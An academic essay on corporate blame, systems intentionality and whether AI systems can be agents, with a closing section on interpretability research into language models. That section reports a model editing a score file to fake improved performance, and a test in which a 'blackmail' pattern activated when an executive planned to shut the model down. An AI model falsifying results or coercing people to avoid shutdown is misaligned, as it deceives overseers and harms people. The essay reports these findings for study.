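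Neither point is convincing. The don is innocent of the murder only because he gave no order. If he had told a gunman to kill Sollozo, he would surely have been responsible for the killing, even if the gunman was free to refuse. And the people who give an order need not be the people who receive it. The holding company set the group's policy, and three employees of its subsidiaries acted on it. Nor is it odd for the same people to give and receive an order, since the members of a club can vote to raise the subscription and then all have to pay it.

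### The mole at BP

We sometimes do bad things without being responsible for them, because somebody has tripped us, threatened us or deceived us. A good theory of corporate blame should therefore allow for a company that did something bad but had an excuse. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that existing theories can't, because they make the company responsible by default whenever no individual is.

Bhargava and Velasquez use the example of the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, for which many people blamed BP. The authorities never found eleven of the rig's workers (Shoemaker 2019). Suppose we decide that no individual was responsible, and so we blame BP. Then we learn that a mole working for a foreign official caused the spill, and that BP's policies had nothing to do with it. BP is clearly not responsible. But Bhargava and Velasquez think defenders of corporate blame can't say what we were mistaken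 about, since we have learnt almost nothing new about BP itself.

On French's account, our mistake was to think that the spill came from BP's policies and procedures, when it came from somebody who was using his job at BP to carry out another organisation's plan. BP may be just as we thought it was, but it isn't connected to the spill in the way we thought. French can explain this because he blames a company only if its policy is connected to what happened. A theory on which we blame the company only because nobody else is available couldn't explain it.

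Still, this shows that the spill was not BP's act, rather than that BP had an excuse for it. Bhargava and Velasquez consider a better example, in which a group does something bad because somebody threatens to kill one of its members if it doesn't. They accept that this may excuse the group. But they object that the group's attitudes here are largely those of its members, whereas the most persuasive evidence for corporate minds comes from cases in which a group's attitudes differ from its members'. They want an example of an excused company whose attitudes aren't just its members', and they say that one "does not come to mind easily".

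We can construct an example from the board whose premise-based procedure requires a recall that every director opposes. Suppose the company carries out the recall and fits a replacement part, which injures several people because the supplier forged its safety tests. The company caused these injuries by acting intentionally, for reasons that had not persuaded any director to favour a recall. But it had checked the part as carefully as anyone could expect, so it can plead ignorance, just as a person could.

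Pettit's conditions already allow this plea, since he treats ignorance, pressure and obstruction as excuses. Rich had also argued that a company can plead duress in very limited circumstances. So it is an exaggeration to say that the theories allow no corporate excuses, though Rich agrees that theorists have neglected the subject.

### Can a company feel guilty?

Many sceptics argue that a moral agent must be capable of emotion, and that companies aren't. Someone who never felt guilt might know that other people disapprove of lying without seeing why that should matter to him. Bhargava and Velasquez add that blame normally has a "sting". When we punish a company, the people who feel it are usually the shareholders.

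In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess replied to the sceptics by arguing that corporate agents can have the capacities that matter in guilt and indignation. On this approach, what matters is what guilt does. A guilty person recognises that he did wrong, and tends to admit it, make amends and behave differently. A company's procedures can produce all of this, whether or not it feels like anything to be the company.

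Rich goes further and says that companies really have emotions. She thinks a company's emotions draw on those of various members, although their range is narrower than a human's because a company exists for particular purposes. For example, an oil company might be horrified by a spill because the people who work there are. Rich also doubts that morality depends on emotion as closely as the sceptics suppose. But her account of duress requires companies to be capable of fear, because duress excuses someone who acts out of fear.

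A difficulty with Rich's view is that members often feel different things. After a spill, the engineers may be distraught, the lawyers nervous and the traders indifferent. If we say that the company's emotion is the one that shapes what it does next, then the feeling matters because of its effects, which is close to Björnsson and Hess's position. If the engineers weep and the company carries on as before, it seems more accurate to say that only the engineers feel guilty.

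What we want from blame therefore matters. If we want a wrongdoer to recognise what it did and put it right, a company that can do so seems a reasonable target even if it feels nothing, but not if we want the wrongdoer to suffer. The lawyer G. R. Sullivan, whom Rich quotes and disagrees with, holds that there is no basis for retribution against companies and that only the consequences could justify punishing them.

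### Punishing the innocent

When a company pays a fine, its shareholders may lose money, some employees may lose their jobs and customers may have to pay more, although most of these people did nothing wrong. In a passage that Bhargava and Velasquez quote, Hasnas calls this collective punishment. He considers it unjust, though he doesn't deny that the fear of it leads managers to set up compliance programmes and discourages wrongdoing by employees.

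One reply is that punishing individuals harms innocent people too. If a father goes to prison, his children suffer, but the court isn't punishing them. This reply doesn't defend Pettit's argument that finding a company responsible gives its shareholders an incentive to put checks on the board. That argument relies on the shareholders' loss to motivate them, so the loss isn't a side effect of the punishment.

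Garrett's distinction between blame and liability suggests another reply. He says that people who join an association risk having to meet its moral debts, especially if they have benefited from it. That seems fair to a shareholder who has collected dividends for years from a company that underpaid women, but it is much less fair to a cleaner who loses her job because of what the board did. A court could spare some of the innocent by ordering the company to change its procedures under an outside monitor, although this costs money too.

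Hasnas's objection is about what we may do to a company, but a company could be to blame even if every way of punishing it were unjust. We could still say that it acted wrongly and that it ought to admit this and change. Velasquez worries that such talk will distract us from the individuals who carried out the act. It might, but Pettit insists that we can blame both a company for distributing contaminated food and the negligent employees, and his conditions don't require us to choose between them.

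### Failing to change

Under French's principle of responsive adjustment, when an agent learns that its conduct led to a harm it didn't intend, we expect it to change that conduct so that the harm doesn't happen again. If it fails to change when it could and has no good reason not to, we may then blame it for the original harm.

Take the firm that adopted a cheaper way of disposing of its waste:

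1. In March the waste poisons a river. The firm didn't intend this and had no reason to expect it.
2. In June the firm's scientists report that the waste killed the fish.
3. The board reads the report and keeps the method because it is cheap.

In March the firm was already accountable in French's sense, but it could fairly answer that it couldn't have known. After the board's decision, it can no longer say that it regrets what happened and will prevent it from happening again.

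It is less clear why a decision in June should affect how much we blame the firm for March. The decision can't have caused the first poisoning or changed what the firm intended at the time. It may be evidence of the firm's attitude in March, because a firm that doesn't mind killing fish in June probably didn't mind then either. But in that case the decision only reveals a fault that was already there, and it may mislead us if a new board has taken over since. French needs the stronger claim that the firm makes the earlier harm its own by continuing to use the method once it knows what it does.

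This is difficult to accept. A second firm might poison another river just as innocently and stop as soon as it finds out. The two firms would have behaved identically until June, yet French's principle implies that only the first is to blame for its poisoning in March. It seems more accurate to blame the first firm for every poisoning after June and for its indifference to the one in March. This weaker version of the principle agrees with Pettit's view that a company may need time to correct its first failures but can't use that excuse indefinitely.

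Caulfield and Laufer suggest a way to support the weaker version. They recommend working out what duties companies have before anything goes wrong, and expect judgements about blame to follow from those duties. One such duty could be to find out about the harm one causes and correct it. The first firm breached that duty in June, so we can blame it without revisiting what happened in March. They also observe that a firm's behaviour after an offence influences prosecutors and regulators more than its culpability for the offence does. That resembles French's principle, but a prosecutor may treat a repentant firm leniently simply to encourage others to cooperate.

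Responsive adjustment suits companies fairly well, because a company can often change its procedures more easily than a person can change their character, and outsiders can check whether it has done so. The principle also limits how often a company can use the same excuse. If BP discovered that a mole had caused an oil spill and left its controls unchanged, it would have a much weaker excuse when a second mole did the same.

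## Companies that act through software

Many companies now let software make decisions that employees used to make, such as whether to grant a loan or deduct a fee. Some people think such software could be an agent in its own right, but we can also treat it as part of a company's decision structure and ask what the company did and what it meant to do.

A credit officer who turns down a loan application has a reason, and if she is senior enough, the identification principle attributes that reason to the bank. Suppose instead that a model turns down a thousand applications overnight. The directors approved the model and engineers trained it, but probably none of them chose any particular rejection or even knows about it. The principle can attribute to the bank the directors' decision to use the model and whatever they knew about it, but not a reason for rejecting a particular applicant, because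 no person had such a reason.

Broader attribution rules don't help much if they still depend on a human's state of mind. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, describe an Australian rule that gives a company the state of mind of whichever employee or agent engaged in the misconduct, however junior. That rule would cover the credit officer, but replacing her with software removes the person whose state of mind the rule would attribute to the bank. Britain's new test for senior managers also requires a guilty individual, and Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* says the search for such a person is becoming "senseless".

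Legislators could make companies liable regardless of their state of mind. Australia's ban on misleading conduct, for example, generally applies whatever the company intended. Bant argues that intention still matters, because judges consider it when they set the penalty and because calling a company strictly liable condemns it less than saying it acted deliberately. Judging whether a company is morally to blame also requires asking about its state of mind.

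### Recipes, fees and pancakes

Bant's answer is systems intentionality, her model for finding a company's state of mind in its systems. She compares a system to a recipe. If you know which recipe somebody has chosen and is following, you know roughly what she means to make, and it makes no difference whether she beats the eggs by hand or uses a programmable food processor. Applied to a company, the method goes roughly like this:

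1. Describe the system as the company really runs it. The evidence includes what employees say, how the company trains and pays them, and how it handles complaints. The official handbook counts only if people follow it.
2. Treat the conduct itself as intentional, because companies adopt systems in order to get things done.
3. Ask what result the system is apt to produce. If it always or usually produces that result, a court may find that the company intended the result as well.
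4. Ask what the company must know in order to run the system. Nobody can follow a cake recipe without knowing something about flour and eggs.
5. Look at what the company does when the system causes harm. If it carries on without checking or correcting anything, it may be reckless or even dishonest.

Bant imagines following a cake recipe and getting pancakes. The first few times, this may be a mistake. But if she keeps following the same steps, and especially if she starts selling the results, she is making pancakes on purpose, whatever the recipe is called.

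She says that this method involves no inference, because a system embodies the company's intention as well as revealing it. This distinguishes her view from that of Diamantis, who thinks we should infer a company's state of mind. She is not entirely consistent, since she later calls one "inference" of intention "irresistible". A judge would probably examine the same evidence on either view. But if a system is only evidence of the company's intention, the intention itself must be somewhere else in the company, and an individualist will say that there is nothing else there except people.

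The third step needs care because a system can reliably produce effects that aren't its purpose. A bus company's timetable produces exhaust fumes, for example, but the company doesn't need the fumes to run its service. One of Bant's own examples suggests a better test, which is whether a scheme needs the effect in order to work. A firm called National Exchange wrote to the members of another company, offering to buy their shares for much less than they were worth. The second page of the offer gave a correct range of values, yet 257 people accepted. The scheme could make money only if some recipients were too inexperienced to see that the deal was bad, so exploiting them was the point of it.

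The Australian financial group AMP is a harder case. Between 2015 and 2019, its automated systems charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice. Executives of large Australian banks who had to explain similar charges to a public inquiry typically denied knowing about them, vouched for their staff and blamed system errors. Bant answers that there was no such error at AMP, because the software kept deducting fees as it was set to do.

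This shows only that the software ran correctly, and software can correctly follow mistaken instructions. Perhaps whoever designed AMP's system forgot to account for customers dying. Bant allows for this, but she thinks the lack of any working check may show that AMP had decided not to care. It may, but people can also forget to set up a check. Her argument is much stronger for the period after somebody told AMP about the problem, because AMP kept taking the money.

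### The college that removed its safeguards

Two Australian judges have since reasoned in much the same way as Bant, in a case that did not involve AI. Captain Cook College sold vocational courses under a government loan scheme. The government paid the fees straight to the college, and after a cut-off date the student owed the government those fees plus 20 per cent. The college knew that people might be enrolled without realising it, or on courses that did not suit them, sometimes because of a recruiting agent's misconduct. In September 2015 it removed two controls that had reduced this risk. According to the law firm JWS, the case concerned about $54 million that the college claimed and kept for such students.

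Australia's consumer regulator sued the college, its parent company Site, and Mr Wills, who was Site's chief operating officer and for a time the college's acting chief executive. All three lost, and in August 2024 the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, dismissed their appeals. The court's official summary, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), states that the college had engaged in an unconscionable system of conduct and that Mr Wills was knowingly concerned in it.

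In the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Justice Edelman, who preferred the phrase "systems liability", held that a court can establish a company's state of mind without evidence about any responsible individual. Both concluded that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. Gordon and Edelman were two of the seven judges. The court's case page lists "corporate systems liability" among its key phrases, but the official summary does not mention the idea. It therefore seems premature for LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, to credit the High Court as a whole with this approach.

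The court also held the parent company, Site, liable, using the older method of attributing the knowledge and conduct of an executive, Mr Wills, to the company. The same case therefore involved both methods, because two judges found the subsidiary's state of mind in its enrolment process.

The statute made the new approach easier to adopt because it says that the ban on unconscionable conduct can apply to a "system of conduct or pattern of behaviour", even if nobody has identified a particular victim. A judge in a fraud trial might have no such wording to rely on. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* points out that the court found against the college without evidence that its decision makers wanted the risks to materialise. The college's state of mind looks more like recklessness than like National Exchange's plan to exploit people.

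Pursuit argues that the college was "necessarily" aware of its own safeguards, and in this case it surely was. But by the time a company changes a system, it may have forgotten what it knew when it adopted it. Suppose a factory fits a valve after an accident, everyone who remembers the accident retires, and thirty years later a new manager removes the valve to save money. The factory once knew what the valve was for, and its old procedures may still reflect that knowledge, but it would be odd to say that the factory removed the valve knowing of the danger.

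Courts elsewhere may be slower to accept the model. Bant and Faugno report that the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, considered it in 2022 but did not recommend adopting it immediately. The Commission thought it might be useful later for particular offences.

### Whose system is it?

Bant acknowledges a debt to French and borrows his account of corporate policies, which describe in general terms what a company believes about its business and how it means to operate. In her model, systems put these policies into practice. She also distinguishes a company's real policies from its formal ones, a distinction French also needs.

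French starts with a decision and asks whether the recognition rules make it the company's, whereas Bant starts with something the company does repeatedly. Her method can therefore cover practices that nobody decided on, such as leaving old posters in Tesco's windows. But it is less useful when a company does something once, as Gulf did when it joined the cartel. For such cases, Bant accepts the usual legal rules about board decisions and proposes her model as an addition to them.

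Recognition rules also determine what is not the company's act, and Bant still needs a way to do this. Suppose a hacker breaks into a bank and alters its lending model to reject everyone called Smith. The altered model is a system apt to produce those rejections, but the bank doesn't intend them. This must be because the bank never adopted the altered model. To say what counts as adopting a model, we need to know who at the bank may approve one and what they have to do, which French's rules specify. If the bank discovers the change and decides to keep it, the altered model becomes the bank's own. Bant seems to recognise the need for such rules, since she mentions "de facto rules of recognition", along with training and incentives, when she explains how an informal practice becomes a company's system.

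Software creates a difficulty for French too. He redescribes what executives do as the company's act, but no executive is doing anything when a bank's model rejects an applicant. French would have to start with the directors' vote to use the model, which was also the bank's decision. The rejections follow from that vote much as the light in a room follows from flicking a switch. Davidson doubted that we do what we merely cause other people to do. Unless the software is itself an agent, nobody between the bank and the applicant chooses to reject her, so his doubt doesn't apply. Velasquez's objection that a company doesn't directly control the bodies that carry out its plans is also somewhat weaker here, because ordinary software can't resign or object to an order.

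A company's automated acts may be easier to attribute to it than its employees' acts, but the company's intentions may be harder to identify because it may not know what its software is doing.

### A lender that leaves its model running

Consider a lender that uses a model to decide who gets a loan:

1. In January the directors approve the model in order to reduce bad debts. It has learned from old loans to mark down anyone with a gap in employment, so it rejects many women who have taken maternity leave, although they repay as reliably as other borrowers. This is unlawful. The lender never tested for it, and nobody there knows.
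2. In June an analyst discovers the pattern and reports it to the directors.
3. The directors leave the model running, because replacing it would cost more than the lost business is worth.

Laws against discrimination often apply whatever the lender intended, so it might be liable from the start. But its state of mind still matters to how much we blame it, and the principles describe that state of mind as follows:

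| | January | After the directors' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Identification principle | The lender chose to use the model but doesn't know that it discriminates | The lender knows, because its directors know |
| French's systems principle | The rejections are the lender's own acts, but it doesn't discriminate intentionally | The lender has decided to continue, knowing that it discriminates |
| Bant's systems intentionality | The lender intends to reject applicants as the model does, and may be reckless for not testing it | The lender knows, and a court may find that it intends to discriminate |

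Bant's fourth step attributes to a company only what it must know to run the system, so her account does not imply that the lender already knows about the discrimination in January, even though the pattern is part of its system. Unlike a cook, who has to know about eggs, a lender can run a model for years without knowing why it rejects anyone. The lender did know, or should have known, that a model trained on old loans might repeat old prejudices. If that risk was obvious and the lender did not try to check for it, Bant has good grounds for calling the lender reckless. On French's account the lender is also accountable, because the discrimination resulted directly from something it did intentionally, though it may try to plead ignorance.

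After June, everyone agrees that the lender knows. Whether it *intends* to discriminate is less clear. These women would have been good customers, and the directors would happily lend to them if the change cost nothing. Bant would probably say that the lender does intend it, since she finds the inference of specific intention irresistible in AMP's case once the company had learned of the problem and carried on. That goes too far unless "intends" covers every result one knows one's actions will have, as the law in some places allows. A man who drills a wall late at night knows that he is waking the neighbours, but he isn't drilling in order to wake them. We can still blame him, and we can blame the lender for knowingly treating people unlawfully to save money.

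The verdicts also differ if the report never reaches the directors. Suppose it goes to the head of lending, who is too junior to count as the lender's directing mind, and he files it away. Under the identification principle, the lender still doesn't know what the report says. If the lender's rules put him in charge of the model, French can say that his decision to leave it alone was the lender's, and Bant can say that the lender keeps running a system after learning what it does. If the rules instead required him to pass the report on, and he hid it to protect his bonus, the decision looks like his own. It would look like the lender's again if managers there routinely hid such reports and nobody minded.

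### Control, benefit and negligence

Criminal lawyers have suggested a simpler way to hold such companies responsible. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend argues that states which already hold companies criminally responsible could extend this to harm caused by robots (his term for any AI device) that a company controls and benefits from. He doubts that the identification approach can do this, because a robot's actions lack the quality of blameworthy human decisions and so there is no guilt to transfer to the company. He prefers to base the company's guilt on its own defective organisation, such as a failure to train or supervise the robot properly.

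Weigend takes the conditions of control and benefit from Diamantis. A company controls an algorithm if it has the power to design it, modify it, override its decisions or switch it off. Since many companies may have such power over the same algorithm, Diamantis adds that the company must also benefit from what the algorithm does. Weigend also requires that the company was at least negligent and could have avoided the harm with proper care. He fears that without this condition, the threat of punishment would discourage companies from using robots that are useful on the whole. But if the law never punished companies for what their robots do, companies might replace employees with robots to escape liability.

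Negligence matters if the lender bought its model from a software firm. The firm designed the model, the lender can switch it off, and both make money from it, so both would meet a standard based only on control and benefit. If the firm had warned the lender to test the model on its own applicants and the lender hadn't done so, the lender would be the one that met Weigend's negligence condition.

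Weigend wants special rules for cases in which nobody can trace the harm to a particular human source, yet he also says that human agents of the company must have been at least negligent. He may mean that a prosecutor must show that somebody at the company should have supervised the robot, but need not identify that person. Such proof would not show that the company intended anything, and Weigend doesn't claim that it would. He calls corporate criminal responsibility a product of "crime-preventive pragmatism" and doubts that a company can properly bear the moral blame that goes with punishment.

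### Muscles of a bureaucracy

In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant asks how models like hers might help hold governments to account as they automate more of their work. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) also write about public bodies in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, but they want responsibility to stay with people. They don't regard AI systems as mere tools, since some are now general-purpose and can act without a person directing each step. But they also deny that such systems can bear responsibility. Bureaucracies control officials through rewards and penalties, and an official can't switch off her dislike of prison, whereas an engineer can change or delete whatever makes an AI system respond to a penalty.

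Schmitz and Bryson suggest that AI systems should instead be the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of an organisation, which increase what its people can do without taking over their responsibility. They worry about what they call an "ethics sink", where blame that should fall on somebody disappears because people wrongly treat a machine as a moral agent. They insist that ethics sinks result from choices about design, and they propose three rules for avoiding them:

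- Keep clear and just lines of accountability that run to human beings.
- Make sure that the people who work with an AI system can check that it is working correctly.
- Use AI only where it doesn't make the organisation less legitimate or less able to provide long-term stability.

These are sensible rules, but the comparison with muscles doesn't show that only people can be responsible. When my arm moves, we hold me responsible, not my arm, so if software is the muscle of a benefits office, this suggests that the office acted. French could welcome the comparison, since his critics complained that companies have no bodies. Schmitz and Bryson therefore need their argument about penalties to reach their conclusion. That argument rules out holding the software responsible, but it less clearly rules out holding a company responsible, since a company can lose money or its licence and may change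 its behaviour to avoid this.

Their second rule is also harder to follow than it sounds. They point out that an official can check a system's results without understanding how it works internally. If it highlights the disputed points in two documents, she can read the documents and see whether it found them. But an official who reviewed the lender's rejections one at a time might find nothing wrong, because each woman did have a gap in her employment. The discrimination would show up only when somebody compared thousands of decisions. If the organisation gives nobody that job, it would be blaming the official who signed off the rejections for something she had no way to see.

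## Does a single AI system have a decision structure of French's kind?

An AI system might have its own decision structure, besides being part of a company's. If so, what it does could be its own act, as joining the cartel was Gulf's. Bhargava and Velasquez mention that Alan Singer, writing in the pragmatist tradition, made an early attempt to connect corporate and artificial agency. Singer pointed out that if we imagine a firm run by AI systems, the debate about corporate agents becomes a debate about artificial ones. But his imaginary firm has a decision structure because it is a firm, and it is less obvious that a single AI system has one.

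### A refund assistant

Suppose an online shop uses an AI system to answer complaints and pay refunds. Its main part is a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The shop rents the model from the developer that trained it. The shop has added written instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation, a filter that blocks offensive replies, and a payment program that pays the refunds the model orders but rejects any above £50 unless an employee approves it.

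French's parts correspond to the assistant's roughly as follows:

| French's part | Gulf | The refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Executives, managers and clerks, in order of rank | The model writes replies and orders refunds, the filter checks replies, and the payment program pays |
| Procedural rules | A vote counts only if the voters had authority to decide | The payment program pays only up to £50 without approval |
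| Policy | Gulf aims to increase its profits | The developer's statement of how the model should behave, and the shop's instructions |
| Members' acts that the structure combines | Reports and votes | Calculations inside the model, and the output of the other programs |
| Test for a stray act | A clerk who signs for Gulf has no authority to do so | Unclear |

The roles match fairly well, but the procedural rules do different things. French's rules determine whether something counts as a decision. If the executives vote over dinner, they have voted, but Gulf hasn't decided anything. The £50 limit resembles a rule that the board must approve large loans, but it only determines whether the money leaves the shop's account. If a fault lets an £80 refund through, it takes a person to say that the refund was invalid.

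The policy row is the most interesting. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers publish documents that set out how they want their models to behave, for example that a model should be honest. Such principles can change what a model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes training a model only on what it would write if somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in tests, even though the training did not include the tasks themselves. The longer paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adds that most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers suppressed the internal patterns that this training had produced. French could not show as much about Gulf's profit policy, which may have had no influence on three bribed executives.

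Still, a published behaviour policy doesn't settle which of a model's outputs are the system's own acts, as French's account requires. It only gives a standard for judging them. An assistant that lies to a customer breaks its developer's policy, but the lie still came from the assistant. If we treated the policy as a recognition rule, nothing that broke it would be the assistant's own act, so no AI system could do wrong by its developer's standards. By the same reasoning, a firm whose handbook forbids bribery would escape blame for its bribes.

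The policy also belongs to the developer, not the assistant. Gulf's board can change Gulf's policies, but the assistant has no procedure for changing the developer's document or the shop's instructions. The shop, not the document, determines how large a refund the payment program will pay.

### A structure without members

The most important difference, which the table's fourth row obscures, is that French redescribes an act that was already intentional, the executives' vote, as Gulf's decision. Each part of the model multiplies numbers by values fixed in training and passes on the results, and no part does this intentionally under any description. The model's internal operations therefore include no intentional acts that French's licence would allow us to redescribe.

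French's account might seem not to need the intentions of a corporation's members. He allows that Gulf's reason for joining the cartel differed from the reasons of all three executives, and Davidson's criterion requires only some description under which the act is intentional. Perhaps a description of what the whole system does could meet that criterion.

Members' intentions matter in French's theory in two ways. First, people keep a recognition rule in force by following it and criticising those who don't. The numbers that make up a neural network can't accept rules or criticise violations. Second, a company's policy normally affects its decisions because employees know the policy and take it into account. In an AI assistant, training has to make the policy affect decisions instead, and it does so without any part of the model understanding the policy.

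The developer's engineers and the shop's staff certainly intend things. But if we counted them as the assistant's members, we would be describing an organisation that uses software, and the refunds would be the organisation's acts.

Bhargava and Velasquez's main objection to using companies as a model for AI is that AI agents have no members. They use "AI agent" to mean a human-made device that perceives its surroundings and decides for itself, with some degree of intelligence or rationality, what to do. They argue that a company is made up of agents and acts through them, whereas an AI agent neither consists of agents nor needs to act through any.

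They illustrate this with a program that approves mortgages in a racist pattern because a racist wrote it. The programmer later gives up his racist beliefs, but the program does not change. If all the members of a racist group gave up theirs, the group would change too, because they would start to get rid of its racist policies and traditions.

The second half of this example is too optimistic. AT&T's managers could have sincerely given up their prejudices and kept using brochures whose effect they had never noticed. Still, a brochure does nothing unless somebody hands it out, whereas the mortgage program runs without its programmer. A lender that runs such a program falls in between, since its staff could all reform and the lender would still reject the same applicants until someone on the staff looked at the program.

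Bhargava and Velasquez also say that no human takes part in an AI agent's acts once it is built. That doesn't quite fit the refund assistant, which does nothing until a customer writes to it. But the customer isn't part of the assistant, any more than someone who asks a clerk for a refund is part of the clerk.

Bhargava and Velasquez then consider the usual moral arguments for and against blaming companies, and find that several no longer make sense when there are no members. Punishing a company may encourage its members to reform it, but an AI agent has no members to encourage. Critics of corporate blame worry that we might sacrifice individuals for the good of the company, but this worry doesn't apply to a computer and its chips. They conclude that anyone who thinks an AI agent can be responsible should argue for this directly, without appealing to companies.

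They add that the direct argument may be easier for AI. They excuse companies by comparing them to a man whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered, and they think an AI agent lacks this excuse because it can act without its programmers. This seems wrong, because the man is excused by what the neuroscientist did to him earlier, and she doesn't need to be there when he commits the crime. A developer who trains a model also fixes in advance how it will tend to behave. If the excuse works for anything, it seems to work better for the assistant than for Gulf, whose members can argue with one another and change their minds. So the AI case does need its own argument, but I doubt it will be easier.

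### One agent instead of many

The functional account of agency can be applied directly to a single AI system, because its definition of an agent doesn't mention members. The assistant seems to have something like a representation of each complaint and a goal of settling it, and it can act by paying a refund. If it also tries other ways of settling a complaint when the first fails, we might say that it intends to settle the complaint, at least in the thin sense in which Danley's chess computer intends to take a bishop.

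This preserves the idea that an AI system has intentions, but not the parallel with French. He uses a company's decision structure to identify which of many people's acts are also acts of the company. If the assistant is a single agent, it has no members whose acts need to be sorted in this way, and its internal organisation is more like a brain than an organisation chart.

Fourie's typology from August 2026 classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. He uses French's decision structure to explain how a collective can be an agent. He classifies the company as a collective, non-human agent whose legal agency is "conventional" and whose moral agency is "contested". He classifies an AI system, however, as an individual, non-human agent, and calls both its legal and its moral agency "controversial". He thinks it unlikely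 that any AI system is a moral agent.

Fourie also describes a stricter view, on which an agent must set its own boundaries, have norms that come from what it needs to continue existing, and actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to large language models and conclude that the models are not agents. A company arguably comes closer to meeting the conditions than the refund assistant, because it will cease to exist if it runs out of money and it usually takes steps to avoid this.

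### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that systems built like today's language models can't be morally responsible, however complex their functional organisation. On his account, a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does. To do that, it must be able to regard its actions as its own, and its thoughts must have intrinsic intentionality.

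"Intentionality" here means being about something, not doing something on purpose. It is intrinsic if a thought has meaning for the thinker, and derived if somebody else supplies the meaning. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken. Keshet says a thermometer that reads 22°C in a freezing room is broken rather than mistaken, because the reading means nothing to the thermometer. He thinks a language model's output is like the thermometer's reading.

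The title of his paper refers to how a model produces text:

1. The model receives the text so far, divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. It gives every possible next token a probability.
3. A sampling procedure selects one token. It may always take the most probable one, or draw at random from the most probable few.
4. The new token joins the text, and the process starts again.

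Because of the random draw, the assistant might grant a refund in one conversation and refuse an identical request in the next. Keshet argues that this variation doesn't amount to choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of the result.

He is right about that, but a defender of artificial agency needn't rely on randomness. If the shop sets the assistant to always choose the most probable token, the random draw is gone, but the assistant is no more or less of an agent. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between two trains still goes to work on purpose. How the model arrives at the probabilities matters more. If "refund" is the most probable token because the model has represented the customer's vase as broken and the shop's terms as covering breakages, the assistant has something that looks quite like a reason.

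Keshet replies that the probabilities only reflect statistical patterns in language, because training rewards a model for predicting text and not for understanding it. He says the same of newer models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. But a complete description of a system in terms of probabilities doesn't rule out other true descriptions of it. A chemist could describe everything that happens in a brain without mentioning beliefs. The goal of training also doesn't settle what training produces. Natural selection, for example, favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it has produced parents who love their children.

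So Keshet has to rely on older arguments from John Searle and Stevan Harnad. Searle holds that following formal rules for handling symbols isn't enough to understand them, and Harnad holds that symbols connected only to other symbols have no meaning of their own. Keshet admits that some models now take in images and sound as well as text, but he cites studies in which their answers still depend mainly on the text.

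Anyone who accepts these arguments will reject the functional account altogether, and will probably have to reject corporate intentions too. A contract means something to the executives who sign it, but it is hard to see what it could mean to Gulf apart from what it means to people. Velasquez would welcome this result. French could reply that Gulf's documents get their meaning from the people who write and read them as members of Gulf. If that reply works, having members gives a corporation another advantage.

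Keshet's point about commitment is more useful for comparing AI systems with companies. He observes that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises and later produce a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. A company also contradicts itself, for example when its sales staff promise something that its lawyers deny. But it has rules for settling which statement counts as the company's, and people who will hold the company to it.

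Suppose the refund assistant promises £40 on Monday to a customer who writes again on Tuesday. Unless the shop's software has kept a record, nothing in the new conversation connects the assistant with Monday's promise. The shop can easily keep a record and give it to the model, and the assistant will then probably do as it promised. But the assistant still depends on the shop to treat Monday's promise as binding. French came to think that making commitments was the core of intending, so this dependence is a more serious problem for applying his later theory to AI than anything about random numbers.

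### Inside the model

Keshet says that similar input and output don't show that a system's states mean anything to it. Researchers can now examine some of what happens between the input and the output. In July 2026, Anthropic published experiments on Claude, its family of language models.

A model processes text in successive layers of calculation. The researchers measured how small changes in a layer's activity affect the chances of each token appearing, then or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. For each token, this gave them a pattern of activity that generally makes the model more likely to produce that token. They call the set of these patterns the "J-space". A pattern can be active even if the model never produces its token.

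In one test, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active before the model answered "8", and when they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered "6". In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model was answering questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to suit China. When they suppressed the J-space altogether, the model still wrote fluently and could pick facts out of a passage, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero.

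These findings are good evidence of structure. Some internal states carry information that many later processes use, and changing those states changes the output in a sensible way. French says that a company's decision structure combines its members' contributions into one decision, and the J-space may similarly combine information from different parts of a text.

The model may not combine everything in one place, however. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of commentaries invited by Anthropic, Patrick Butlin and three others find strong evidence that some of the model's states are available for reasoning and report in a way that others are not. They are unsure whether these states form a unified stream. Some might serve arithmetic and others creative writing, for example, with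 little influence on each other. A company would be similar if its reports went to several offices that rarely communicated.

Another experiment concerns control. The researchers gave the model a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Suppressing the "France" pattern in some of the earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. The pattern apparently helps prevent an answer that the model would otherwise give.

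Evidence of intention is harder to find. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active while it wrote the false figures, and Anthropic says that this reveals the model's intentions. But an active pattern may show only that the model is processing a subject. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and received messages showing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The pattern for "blackmail" became active, yet the model never threatened him in the ordinary version of the test.

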